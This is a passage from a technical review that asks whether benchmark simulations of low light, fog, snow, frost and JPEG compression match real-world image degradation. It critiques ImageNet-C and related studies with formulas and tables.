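Yoshimura and colleagues tested the method on a person detector, which they trained on 18,880 raw photographs, mostly taken in normal light with a fixed camera. The 2,800 test photographs were taken in extreme darkness or in scenes with very bright and very dark areas, and about half also had strong camera shake. The scores below are average precision in per cent, which rises when the detector finds more people, draws fewer false boxes and places its boxes more accurately. Training for every row included random changes in brightness, colour and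 blur.

| Where the training changes happened | Simplest ISP | Adjustable ISP | Elaborate camera ISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the finished picture | 20.4 | – | 46.8 |
| In the raw image, without added noise | 43.3 | 43.8 | – |
| In the raw image, noise added after brightness and colour changes | 43.4 | 47.9 | – |
| In the raw image, noise added after blur as well | 45.3 | 48.3 | – |

Yoshimura and colleagues conclude that their method doubles accuracy, which is true for the simplest ISP, a single brightness curve. But the baseline of 20.4 is weak because they tuned the strength of the ordinary image changes for the elaborate ISP and reused those settings for the simplest one. The simplest ISP's curve takes the fifth root of the raw value, so multiplying a finished picture by 0.1, the lower end of their range, corresponds to reducing the light to a hundred-thousandth.

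With the elaborate ISP, ordinary augmentation reached 46.8, only 1.5 points below the best Rawgment result. That ISP ran in hardware, so the researchers couldn't augment the raw images before they entered it. With a larger detector pretrained on ImageNet, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (52.0 against 51.6).

Most of the gain with the simplest ISP came from changing brightness before the tone curve, and adding noise contributed another 2 points. With the adjustable ISP, noise contributed 4.5 points. Yoshimura and colleagues didn't report separate scores for dark pictures, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from handling darkness better, rather than shake or strong contrast.

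### Training on simulated darkness, testing on real darkness

*Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (2018) introduced ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs of 12 kinds of objects, sorted into ten types of lighting. The paper reports that a network produces very different features for the same object when the light is low, and that a good denoiser doesn't solve the problem. It concludes that networks need more low-light pictures in training.

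In *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection*, Cui, Qi and colleagues made darkened images from ordinary photographs. Their program undoes the tone curve, colour conversion and white balance to get an approximate raw image. It then keeps between 1 and 100 per cent of the light, typically about a tenth, adds shot noise, read noise and rounding errors, and converts the result back into a finished picture.

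One study trained the same detector on several kinds of simulated darkness and tested it on ExDark, a set of real low-light photographs. Multiplying the finished picture by one number gave a score of 69.8 out of 100, and a gamma curve, which raises each value to a power, gave 70.9. Adding shot and read noise after the gamma curve raised the score to 71.3, and simulating darkness in raw data raised it to 71.6. Making the raw simulation more complete by adding the colour mosaic and demosaicing lowered the score to 70.6.

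The whole range is less than 2 points. This may be partly because the method also trains on real night pictures, as Luo and colleagues point out, so it has less to learn from the simulation.

CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night) is a stricter test because its training set contains only daytime pictures. Lengyel and colleagues assembled it from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark. Each of its ten categories has 1,000 training images, 300 daytime test images and 300 nighttime test images.

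A ResNet-18 trained without any changes to brightness or colour scored 79.0 per cent on day pictures and 36.0 per cent on night pictures. Random changes to the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of the finished training pictures, a crude simulation of low light, raised the night score by 12.3 points to 48.3 per cent. The day score was then 80.4 per cent, which left a gap of 32 points. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with light, since the day and night pictures probably come from different collections.

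Lengyel and colleagues narrowed the gap further by giving the network a first layer that detects edges and divides their strength by the local brightness, so a faint edge in a dark area counts as much as a strong one in a bright area. The night score was 59.7 per cent with this layer and random changes to brightness and colour, and 53.6 per cent with the layer alone. The layer improved night accuracy more than the random changes did.

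Luo and colleagues used CODaN to compare ways of darkening the training pictures. In one of them, a small network learns the darkening curves that change a classifier's features most, within limits that keep the picture plausible. The classifier then learns to give the dark and bright versions similar features.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Accuracy on real night pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Day pictures only | 53.3 |
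| Raw darkening with noise, after Cui and colleagues | 56.5 |
| Finished pictures with lower brightness | 58.0 |
| Finished pictures with a gamma curve | 64.0 |
| Finished pictures with learned curves | 65.9 |

The raw simulation, which models the most physics, did worst among the simulations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the last three rows include feature alignment and the raw simulation doesn't. Luo and colleagues also tried several strengths for the brightness and gamma methods and kept the best. But when they removed both the alignment and the search for the most disruptive curves, learned darkening still scored 64.1, well above the raw simulation.

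The raw simulation did even worse on street scenes. Luo and colleagues used 50 night photographs to test networks that label every pixel of an image, and measured how well the labelled regions overlapped with the true ones. The network scored 34.3 per cent when trained without simulated darkness, 28.1 with the raw simulation and 44.9 with learned curves. They attribute the raw simulation's poor result to excessive noise and to settings that suit only particular sensors.

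Shrinking may explain part of this. Reducing a phone picture to 224 pixels wide combines about 81 red readings into each new value. At 10 photons per reading, the total is 810, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 28, or 21 with the read noise assumed earlier. Adding noise for 10 photons to an already small picture therefore makes it far noisier than a shrunken night photograph. The gamma curve adds no noise, and it keeps white areas white while pushing everything else towards black, which looks somewhat like a street with lamps.

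### Photographing the same scene with more and less light

In *Crafting Object Detection in Very Low Light*, Hong, Wei and colleagues (2021) also trained a detector on ordinary pictures that a program had converted to low light. They describe its results in very low light as promising. The system also includes a module that learns to recover the bright image, so the results don't show how much the simulation alone helped.

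Hong and colleagues' test set, LOD, is particularly useful for checking simulations because it contains a long and a short exposure of each scene, more than 2,000 pairs, as both raw and processed images. They drew the boxes around objects in the long exposures, where people can see them. A researcher could darken a long exposure in software and compare a detector's results on it with those on the real short exposure. The lamps and shadows would be the same in both, so any difference would come from the simulation of scarce light.

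Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, made a similar comparison without paired photographs. They selected 500 people photographed in normal light and 500 of similar size photographed in low light, then darkened the normal-light pictures until each person was as dim as the matching one in low light. They repeated this with three separate selections and scored a detector trained on raw photographs by its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

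The detector scored 0.30 on real low-light images and 0.31 on simulated ones with the correct noise and gain. Without the noise, the score rose to 0.33, so the simulated images were slightly too easy. With neither noise nor gain, it fell to 0.26. Each average had an uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.02. Matching the sensor's read noise and black level as well did not change the score.

The noise had a small effect, although the test should have favoured a large one. Pais and colleagues cut the large photographs into slices because shrinking them would have distorted the noise. Gain mattered more in a second experiment, on simulated pictures. They darkened 500 clear pictures of people to a series of light levels, measured in electrons per pixel (the sensor turns each photon it records into one electron).

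| Electrons per pixel | Average precision, gain unchanged | Average precision, gain raised to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,697 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Both columns start from the same number of photons. At 3 electrons, the detector failed completely with the gain unchanged, but it kept about two thirds of its score when the program raised the gain as a camera would. A test that darkens pictures without raising the gain would therefore mostly measure how the detector handles unusually small pixel values.

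Pais and colleagues write that real and simulated samples are indistinguishable according to most of their measures. Equal average scores don't establish that, since a detector could miss different people in the two sets and still get the same score. When the measures required more exact boxes, the detector did better on simulated darkness than on real darkness (0.18 against 0.15 when boxes had to overlap by 80 per cent). This may be because people label dark photographs less accurately. The study used only one detector, so it doesn't show whether tests on simulated darkness would rank several detectors correctly.

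### Extreme darkness and newer test sets

Morawski, Chen and colleagues (2021) created NOD, a set of night photographs for object detection, and separated moderate from extreme darkness, in which most object edges are invisible. Detectors trained on low-light photographs still did worse in extreme darkness than in moderate darkness. A simulation that trained detectors as well as real photographs do could still leave them failing in extreme darkness.

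*Learning to See in the Extremely Dark* (2025), a paper on brightening pictures, starts its simulation from photographs that are already dark. It takes raw pictures of real scenes with exposures 20 to 200 times shorter than normal, adjusts them to light levels measured in a laboratory and adds noise measured from the same cameras. According to the paper, shot noise and Gaussian read noise alone don't describe a sensor in such conditions. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) similarly adds banding and rounding errors when it turns ordinary pictures into dark raw ones for training.

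Recent detectors often train directly on raw images, and several real test sets now exist for them. *FreqAdapt* (2026) uses LOD, the 7,200 photographs in NOD, and AROD, which has 7,785 raw photographs covering 62 kinds of objects in nine conditions, including low light, overexposure and fog. *Dark-ISP* (2025) tests on LOD and NOD, and also on COCO pictures that a program converted to dark raw images. These test sets differ in cameras and objects as well as in whether the darkness is real or simulated, so a different ranking of detectors on the COCO pictures wouldn't by itself show that the simulation is faulty.

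## Do simulated fog and snow behave like real bad weather?

Weather changes the air between the camera and the scene, the surface of the lens and often the scene itself. ImageNet-C imitates fog, snow and frost by laying an effect over a finished picture, without using any information about what the picture shows or how far away anything is. For fog, the result can be compared with a simple physical formula.

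### Fog and distance

Real fog fades distant objects more than near ones. If *J* is the light that an object would send through clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog itself, *d* the distance in metres and *b* the density of the fog, the camera receives

$$I = J\,e^{-bd} + A\,(1 - e^{-bd})$$

With *b* = 0.02 per metre, 82 per cent of the light from an object 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 14 per cent from an object 100 metres away. A cyclist across the street stays clear, while a bus at the far end of the street almost disappears.

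ImageNet-C's fog comes from what Hendrycks and Dietterich call the diamond-square algorithm. The program starts with a coarse grid, sets the midpoint of each square to an average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this at half the spacing until it reaches single pixels. It then stretches the resulting map so that its values *p* run from 0 to 1. In the copy of the code in YAMLE, a picture whose brightest value is 1 becomes

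$$x' = \frac{x + c\,p}{1 + c} = t\,x + (1-t)\,p, \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where the strength *c* rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. This has the same form as the scattering law, with *t* in place of the exponential and the random map in place of the fog's brightness. But *t* is the same for every pixel, whatever its distance.

| Distance of the object | Light surviving real fog, *b* = 0.02 | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
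|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 94% | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 10 m | 82% | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50 m | 37% | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 100 m | 14% | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 200 m | 2% | 40% | 29% | 25% |

At severity 1, the program fades everything as if it were 46 metres away in this fog, and at severity 5 as if it were 69 metres away. Most ImageNet pictures show something much closer. To fade a dog three metres from the camera as much as severity 1 does, real fog would have to be so thick that only 5 per cent of the light survived ten metres. In any ordinary fog, the dog would look nearly normal and the trees behind it would vanish, which might even make the dog easier to classify.

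Daylight fog is bright, so it makes dark things lighter. The simulated fog also darkens parts of the picture, because its random map always includes values near 0. At severity 1, a grey door with a value of 0.5 drops to 0.20 where the map is darkest.

The program also mixes sRGB values, whereas the scattering law applies to light intensity. If fog with an sRGB value of 0.8 replaces half the light from a dark car with a value of 0.2, the camera records about 0.60, while mixing the sRGB values gives 0.50.

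Apart from its cloud pattern, this fog is close to ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, which also shrinks all differences between pixels by one factor. At severity 1, both keep 40 per cent of the original differences. The published scores are consistent with this similarity. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for seven networks, ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet most for brightness (a corruption error of 57), then fog (66) and contrast (71). Its scores for the other twelve corruptions were 75 or higher. VGG-19, an older network, shows the same order.

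A network can largely undo a uniform loss of contrast by applying one rescaling to the whole image. Real fog would need a different rescaling for each distance, so a good score on ImageNet-C's fog may be weak evidence that the network can handle real fog.

Fog severities 3 and 4 have the same strength, *c* = 2.5, but at severity 4 the random offsets shrink more slowly as the grid gets finer, which produces more small wisps. A drop in accuracy between the two therefore measures sensitivity to the fog's texture rather than its amount.

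### Snow and frost

The snow function first whitens the picture, raising a dark grey value of 0.2 to 0.32 at severity 1 and to 0.47 at severity 5. It then adds a layer of white streaks twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees.

Real snowflakes near the lens look large and blurred, while distant ones merge into a haze that hides far objects first. The simulation makes all its streaks the same way and whitens near and far objects alike. It also only brightens the image, although a real snowflake against a bright sky often looks darker than the sky.

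Of ImageNet-C's simulated fog, snow and frost, only frost uses real weather, in the form of pasted-in photographs of ice. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that frost forms on lenses or windows. A camera focused on the street would blur ice that close. The defocus formula gives an estimate for a phone with a 4 mm lens at f/1.8 and a 5 mm wide sensor, focused far away. In a 224-pixel picture, each point of a crystal on a window 10 cm away would become a spot about 4 pixels wide. For ice 5 mm from the lens, the spot would be about 80 pixels wide, and the crystals would blur into a haze. ImageNet-C's frost instead has crisp crystal edges in front of a sharp scene.

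At severity 1 the program adds the frost without dimming the picture, so bright areas exceed the maximum pixel value and turn white. At severity 5 it dims the picture to 60 per cent of its original brightness.

### What an overlay leaves out

The 15 corruptions do not include rain. The closest is spatter, one of the four extra corruptions for tuning, which adds pale turquoise blobs to the image at the three mildest severities and brown mud at the other two.

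Real rain darkens asphalt and makes it reflect headlights and cars. Drops on the lens or windscreen bend light and blur patches of the view. Lying snow covers kerbs, lane markings and parked cars. A network that has learned that roads are dark grey might cope well with falling snow but mislabel a snow-covered road. Thick cloud also reduces the light, which leads to noise or motion blur.

To simulate these effects, a program would need data on which pixels belong to the road, where the lamps are and what the surfaces are made of, and an overlay has none of it.

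Simulated weather could still be useful for testing. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) argue that a model robust to every corruption would have no trouble with weather. Since nobody can test every corruption, they propose testing on a diverse set not used in training. They call this "a useful approximation for predicting performance under natural distortions" such as rain, snow, fog and nightfall. The argument depends on the variety of the corruptions, so no single one has to look real.

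Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to several existing image datasets, including Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. They called the corrupted version Cityscapes-C. ImageNet-C's functions were written for small square images, so the team rewrote them to handle any size and published them on PyPI, the standard repository for Python software.

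### Street scenes in real and synthetic weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the claim with segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. They used models trained on the 2,975 training pictures of Cityscapes, a dataset of streets in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, photographed in ordinary weather. They tested each model on Cityscapes-C at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving pictures taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

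They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, they divided the number of pixels that both the model and the human labels assign to it by the number that either assigns to it, then averaged the results over the categories. If a model marks 100 pixels as car, the labels mark 100, and they agree on 80, the score for cars is 80 / 120, or 0.67.

Agnihotri and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' synthetic and real scores. The study includes 26 combinations of a segmentation design and a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The table's two right-hand columns come from a rough calculation that treats the 26 combinations as independent and their scores as normally distributed. One gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, and the other gives the chance that the synthetic test ranks two models in the same order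 as the real one, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | 95% interval | Same order for two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

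The models' scores on their worst corruption correlated slightly better with their ACDC scores than their mean scores over all corruptions did. The result was similar with other measures. The correlations were between 0.782 and 0.858 for accuracy per category, and between 0.688 and 0.767 for the share of all pixels labelled correctly.

From these figures they concluded that synthetic corruptions "serve as a reliable proxy" for real conditions when comparing models, and that researchers don't need to collect pictures in the wild to do this, with brightness and fog as exceptions. The weak result for brightness is no surprise, because the corruption lightens pictures while night darkens them. They write that synthetic fog does not accurately represent what the atmosphere does to a picture.

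*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, repeats the comparison and reaches the same conclusion with fewer caveats. It describes the correlations for brightness and fog as weak but positive and counts them as further support for using synthetic corruptions. Yet with 26 models, the true correlation could easily be zero in either case. A buyer choosing between two models by their scores on synthetic fog would pick the better one about three times in five.

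### How far the correlation can be trusted

Agnihotri and colleagues don't report correcting for the models' scores on clean images, so their correlations may partly reflect the models' general quality, as with the five imaginary classifiers. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that segmentation models that score higher on clean images also tend to score higher under synthetic corruption, mainly on ADE20K, another dataset of labelled scenes.

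How much this matters depends on figures that the study doesn't give. Suppose clean mIoU correlated at 0.8 with both the synthetic and the real scores. The correlation between synthetic and real scores among models with equal clean mIoU would then be

$$\frac{0.759 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.33$$

so most of the agreement would come from general quality. If clean mIoU correlated at only 0.5 with each, the corresponding figure would be 0.68, and the synthetic test would add a lot. Agnihotri and colleagues could settle this with the clean scores of their 26 models.

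The weak result for fog is evidence that the models' general quality doesn't fully explain the correlations between synthetic and real scores. The same models, with the same clean scores, produced a correlation of 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, so at least one of the two sets of fog scores must depart from the order of clean scores. Scores under synthetic frost predict scores in real fog fairly well, which suggests that the synthetic fog scores are the ones that depart.

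Agnihotri and colleagues hypothesize that frost and real fog affect models in moderately similar ways because frost covers the picture with a semi-transparent layer. Alternatively, all the models may have done almost equally well on synthetic fog at severity 3, so small chance differences would decide their order.

The models are also less varied than their number suggests. The 26 combinations belong to seven designs:

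- SegFormer, in six sizes
- UPerNet, in five sizes, all with a backbone called InternImage
- Mask2Former, with five backbones
- DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+ and PSPNet, each with the same three backbones
- UNet, in one version

Models of the same design often behave alike, so the number of independent cases is probably between seven, the number of designs, and 26. If it were seven, the 95 per cent interval for the overall correlation of 0.759 would run from 0.01 to 0.96. The intervals would be −0.55 to 0.87 for fog and 0.33 to 0.98 for snow, so even the difference between the two would be uncertain.

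A difference between two groups of models could by itself produce a high correlation between synthetic and real scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that models with transformer backbones withstand corruptions much better than those with convolutional backbones, the older type. For example, three convolutional models might score 20, 24 and 28 on synthetic snow and 30, 34 and 30 on real snow, while three transformers score 50, 54 and 58 on synthetic snow and 55, 59 and 55 on real snow. The correlation would be zero within each group but 0.97 across all six models. A buyer could then use the synthetic snow scores to choose a transformer over a convolutional model, which the literature already supports, but not to choose among the transformers.

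Separate correlations for transformers and convolutional models would show whether this happened, but they would be imprecise with about a dozen models in each group.

### What else differs between Cityscapes and ACDC

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in more than the weather. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) filmed it over several days in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside, whereas Cityscapes shows only cities. The two teams also used different cameras. A model can therefore lose accuracy on ACDC because of an unfamiliar mountain road or different colour rendering, so the correlation between synthetic and real scores partly reflects how well models cope with new places.

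The synthetic corruptions, by contrast, are applied to Cityscapes pictures, so only the damage changes. The high correlation for snow is more impressive in one way because it held despite a change of country and camera. But that change also makes it harder to attribute the correlation to snow, since models that transfer well to new surroundings may also be the ones that withstand most kinds of change, including streaks and whitening.

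To make ACDC differ strongly from normal conditions, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool filmed each condition separately and kept only the parts of each recording with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness. ACDC therefore tests severe weather, and results on it are less informative about light drizzle or thin mist. Agnihotri and colleagues used severity level 3 of the synthetic version for all models and didn't match it to ACDC. They acknowledge that repeating the analysis at other severities would be interesting.

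ACDC also allows a cleaner test because it includes recordings of the same scenes in normal conditions. These helped people label objects hidden by bad weather. The extended version of ACDC also has labels for 1,503 of the clear pictures, so a researcher could measure how much worse each model does on the foggy view of a street than on the clear one, then add synthetic fog to the clear pictures and measure the loss again. The place and camera would be the same, so a difference between the two losses would suggest that the synthetic fog differs from real fog, although differences in traffic and sunlight could also contribute.

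The dataset also affects how models rank under synthetic corruption alone. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared models trained and tested on Cityscapes with the same architectures trained and tested on ADE20K. Scores on clean images agreed closely between the two datasets, but scores on each model's worst corruption agreed only weakly, although the 15 corruptions and the severity were the same. Synthetic tests on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide even to synthetic tests on another, which is a reason for caution about using 0.759 as a general figure.

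### Training on simulated fog and rain

Some researchers have simulated weather with more physics, mostly to train models. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2018) added fog to Cityscapes images using the law for how fog scatters light. Cityscapes includes paired images from two side-by-side cameras, which a program can use to estimate the distance of most pixels. They filled the gaps in these estimates, then faded each pixel according to its distance.

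"Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data" reports tests on 101 real photographs of foggy driving scenes. Training on synthetic fog significantly improved segmentation of these photographs, while removing the fog with software beforehand helped only marginally. The experiment shows that synthetic fog with the right dependence on distance is useful for training. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distance, since uniform fog might also have helped. A set of 101 photographs is also too small to measure minor differences between methods.

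Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) simulated rain in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*. Their program simulates falling drops, estimates the light in the scene and draws each streak accordingly. It also adds the fog-like veil that distant rain creates. After further training on these pictures, models scored about 15 per cent higher on object detection and 35 per cent higher on segmentation in real rainy scenes from nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings. These percentages are relative to the models' original scores in rain, so a low starting score makes the same gain in points look larger.

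Adding simulated rain streaks to a picture does not make the road look wet, so in *Rain Rendering for Evaluating and Improving Robustness to Bad Weather* (2021), Tremblay, Halder and colleagues also tried a neural network that learns the general look of rainy pictures from examples, both alone and combined with the simulated drops. People who compared the pictures judged the team's rain up to 73 per cent more realistic than that of earlier methods. Further training on the simulated rain improved detection by 21 per cent and segmentation by 37 per cent.

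Whether simulated fog accounts for distance also matters for testing. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested 61 object detectors on several kinds of image corruption. The detectors kept reasonable scores under most of them but failed almost completely on the fog from 3D Common Corruptions, a set that takes depth into account. The test had no real foggy images for comparison, so the failure could mean that ImageNet-C's flat fog is too easy or that the depth-aware fog was set too thick.

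## Is one pass of JPEG like the compression that real images undergo?

ImageNet-C simulates fog and snow, but its JPEG corruption uses the same kind of encoder as phones and websites. Whether the result resembles a photograph compressed in practice depends on the quality setting, the image's size when it is compressed, and what other software does to it before and after compression.

### How JPEG discards detail

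A JPEG encoder works as follows:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue.
2. It usually halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions, a setting known as 4:2:0, because people see fine colour detail poorly.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value.
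4. It applies a cosine transform, which calculates how strongly each of 64 patterns, from flat to fine, is present in the block.
5. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number called the quantization step and rounds the result to a whole number.

If *f*(*x*, *y*) are the values in a block, the strength of the pattern with *u* half-waves across and *v* half-waves down is

$$F(u,v) = \frac{C(u)\,C(v)}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

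where *C*(0) is 1/√2 and *C* is otherwise 1. These strengths are the coefficients. The first one, *F*(0,0), is eight times the block's average. The decoder multiplies each stored whole number by its step again and reverses the transform.

Rounding causes most of the loss. A table in the file sets the rounding step for each pattern, with larger steps for fine patterns. *X-pire!* (2011) printed the table that Facebook used for brightness at the time, with steps from 3 to 36. A fine pattern with a step of 30 disappears if its strength is below 15.

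### The benchmark's settings and everyday ones

The JPEG quality setting scales a standard table of quantization steps. libjpeg, the most widely used JPEG software, multiplies the table by 50/*Q* if the quality *Q* is below 50 and by 2 − *Q*/50 otherwise. Facebook's 2011 table is exactly the standard table scaled to quality 85.

ImageNet-C compresses each image once, at JPEG quality settings from 25 down to 7. For images of 32 pixels or less, such as those in CIFAR-10, YAMLE uses milder settings, from 80 down to 40.

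Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded 60,000 pictures to each of Facebook, X and Telegram, downloaded them again and estimated the JPEG quality settings. The table compares these settings with the benchmark's. Its last two columns, calculated from libjpeg's scaling, show how coarsely the encoder stores the average brightness of a block. The last column uses a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

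| Where | Quality | Step for the first coefficient | Gap between possible block averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 7 | 114 | 14 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 15 | 53 | 7 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 18 | 44 | 6 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 25 | 32 | 4 |
| Facebook, lowest | 61 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Telegram | 85 | 5 | 0.6 |
| X | 87 | 4 | 0.5 |
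| Facebook, highest | 92 | 3 | 0.4 |

At severity 5, a smooth evening sky turns into flat squares that differ by 14 levels or more. Even Facebook's lowest quality setting uses quantization steps less than half as large as those at severity 1. Camera makers rarely publish their settings, but cameras generally save at high quality too. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 36.2 decibels for Facebook, 37.1 for Telegram and 39.3 for X. Becker and colleagues reported 28.1 for JPEG at severity 1, or about six times Facebook's squared error, although the two studies used different pictures.

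In ImageNet-C, the JPEG blocks are also too large relative to the picture. The benchmark compresses pictures that are already 224 pixels wide, so each picture is 28 blocks across. Facebook shrank wide pictures to 720 pixels before compressing them. Reducing such a picture to 224 pixels for a classifier shrinks each block to about 2.5 pixels wide, and the averaging removes part of the damage. ImageNet-C's pictures are more like thumbnails saved at very low quality and classified without resizing.

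Most people therefore rarely see JPEG damage like ImageNet-C's, except in pictures that have been shared many times. For those pictures, the number and order of the compressions also matter.

### Compressing a picture twice

Suppose one coefficient in a block is 37. An encoder with a step of 10 divides it by 10 to get 3.7 and rounds to 4, which decodes to 40, an error of 3. If another program had first saved the picture with a step of 16, it would have divided 37 by 16 to get 2.3 and rounded to 2, which decodes to 32. The second encoder would then divide 32 by 10 to get 3.2 and round to 3, which decodes to 30. The error is now 7, although the final file uses the same step of 10.

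The two files also differ in which coefficient values can occur. After a single pass with step 10, a coefficient can be any multiple of 10. After a pass with step 16 and then one with step 10, it can be 0, 20, 30, 50, 60, 80 and so on, but never 10, 40 or 70. No single quality setting produces this pattern.

The final file's quality number therefore describes only the last compression. If someone saved a picture at quality 50 and later resaved it at 85, a researcher who simulated it with one pass at 85 would underestimate the damage.

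Saving again with the same step does almost no harm if the blocks line up, because a coefficient of 40 divided by 10 is exactly 4. If three pixels are cropped from the left edge between the two saves, each new block contains parts of two old ones, including the edge between them. The coefficients are no longer multiples of the old step, so the second encoder rounds them again. For large coefficients, the typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, which is 2.9 for a step of 10 and 4.6 for a step of 16. The combined error from the two passes is about 5.4.

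ImageNet-C images have been compressed more than once. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that most ImageNet files are JPEGs of quality 96 and that most are between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. Cameras don't produce pictures that small, so somebody had probably shrunk and resaved them before they entered the collection. The benchmark's code shrinks them again, applies the JPEG corruption, and then saves the result as a lightly compressed JPEG, as it does for every ImageNet-C file. The picture doesn't shift between the last two saves, so their blocks line up and the final save adds little to the damage from the corruption at quality 25 or 7.

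The light final JPEG save has a much larger effect on the noise corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* measured this with two versions of the classifier InceptionV3, one trained normally and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. The figures below are percentage accuracies on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Noise only | Noise, then light JPEG |
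|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 40.3 |

Training on noise raised accuracy by 27 points when the test pictures contained only noise, but by less than 4 when a mild JPEG save followed. At the highest severity, the JPEG save cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57 to 10 per cent, although people can barely see the difference. The network had evidently learned to cope with noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and JPEG changes that noise slightly in every block. A model that improves a lot on uncompressed synthetic noise may therefore improve much less on real photographs.

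Such sensitivity also appears at very mild compression settings. *Fake or JPEG?* tested networks that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real photographs. In their training data, the photographs were JPEGs and the generated pictures were uncompressed. One network had partly learned to detect JPEG compression, so the share of real face photographs it classified as real rose from 80 per cent when they were uncompressed to 95 per cent at quality 95 and 100 per cent at quality 60.

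### What happens to a picture on the way

Real images often go through more than one round of compression. For example, someone might photograph a notice with an iPhone, crop the photo, export it as a JPEG and send it by WhatsApp to someone who posts a screenshot of it on Facebook. The image has then been lossily compressed four times and resized at least twice, and the crop has shifted the compression blocks relative to the picture.

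Researchers have to work out what each platform does by comparing uploads with downloads, and the answers change over time:

- *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (2018) found that Facebook recompressed every upload at quality 71, 72 or 85 with halved colour resolution, while Twitter recompressed only large files.
- *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) found that WhatsApp shrank large pictures to 1600 by 900 pixels and made their files 94 per cent smaller on average. Flickr left files unchanged.
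- *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) describes Facebook's sequence as format conversion, resizing of pictures above 2,048 pixels, a filter that improves their appearance, and JPEG at a quality that depends on the picture. It adds that the filter is hard to determine because it adapts so much to each picture.
- Dell'Anna and colleagues found that Facebook shrank pictures wider than 720 pixels, X those wider than 1,200 and Telegram those taller than 800. X left pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels alone.

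A simulation that reproduced Facebook's JPEG settings perfectly would still omit the enhancement filter, because the filter isn't compression. The size limits in the 2023 and 2025 papers may differ because the limits changed over time or because the images were uploaded differently, since Dell'Anna and colleagues used the platforms' programming interfaces rather than their apps.

Most tests on images that have actually passed through these platforms come from forensics, the detection of fake and altered images. *SDiFL* (2025) tested methods for marking the altered parts of a photograph after it had passed through Facebook, Weibo or WeChat, and all of them lost accuracy. On one set of images, the paper's own method reached an F1 score of 0.499 after Facebook and 0.482 after WeChat. The F1 score accounts for both missed and wrongly marked areas, and a perfect score is 1. These results may not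 be a good guide to object recognition, because forensic programs depend on faint traces that compression erases first, while the color and shape of an object such as a fire engine are still clear at quality 61.

As of 2026, no one seems to have published a test of object classifiers on labelled pictures that have gone through a social platform or messaging app. Uploading enough pictures is feasible, since Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded more than the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. But the ImageNet files themselves would make a poor test, because most are smaller than 768 pixels and X would return those unchanged. A useful test would upload large labelled photographs and compare how much accuracy each classifier loses on the downloads with how much it loses after a single simulated JPEG pass of equal strength.

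### HEIC, WebP, video and learned codecs

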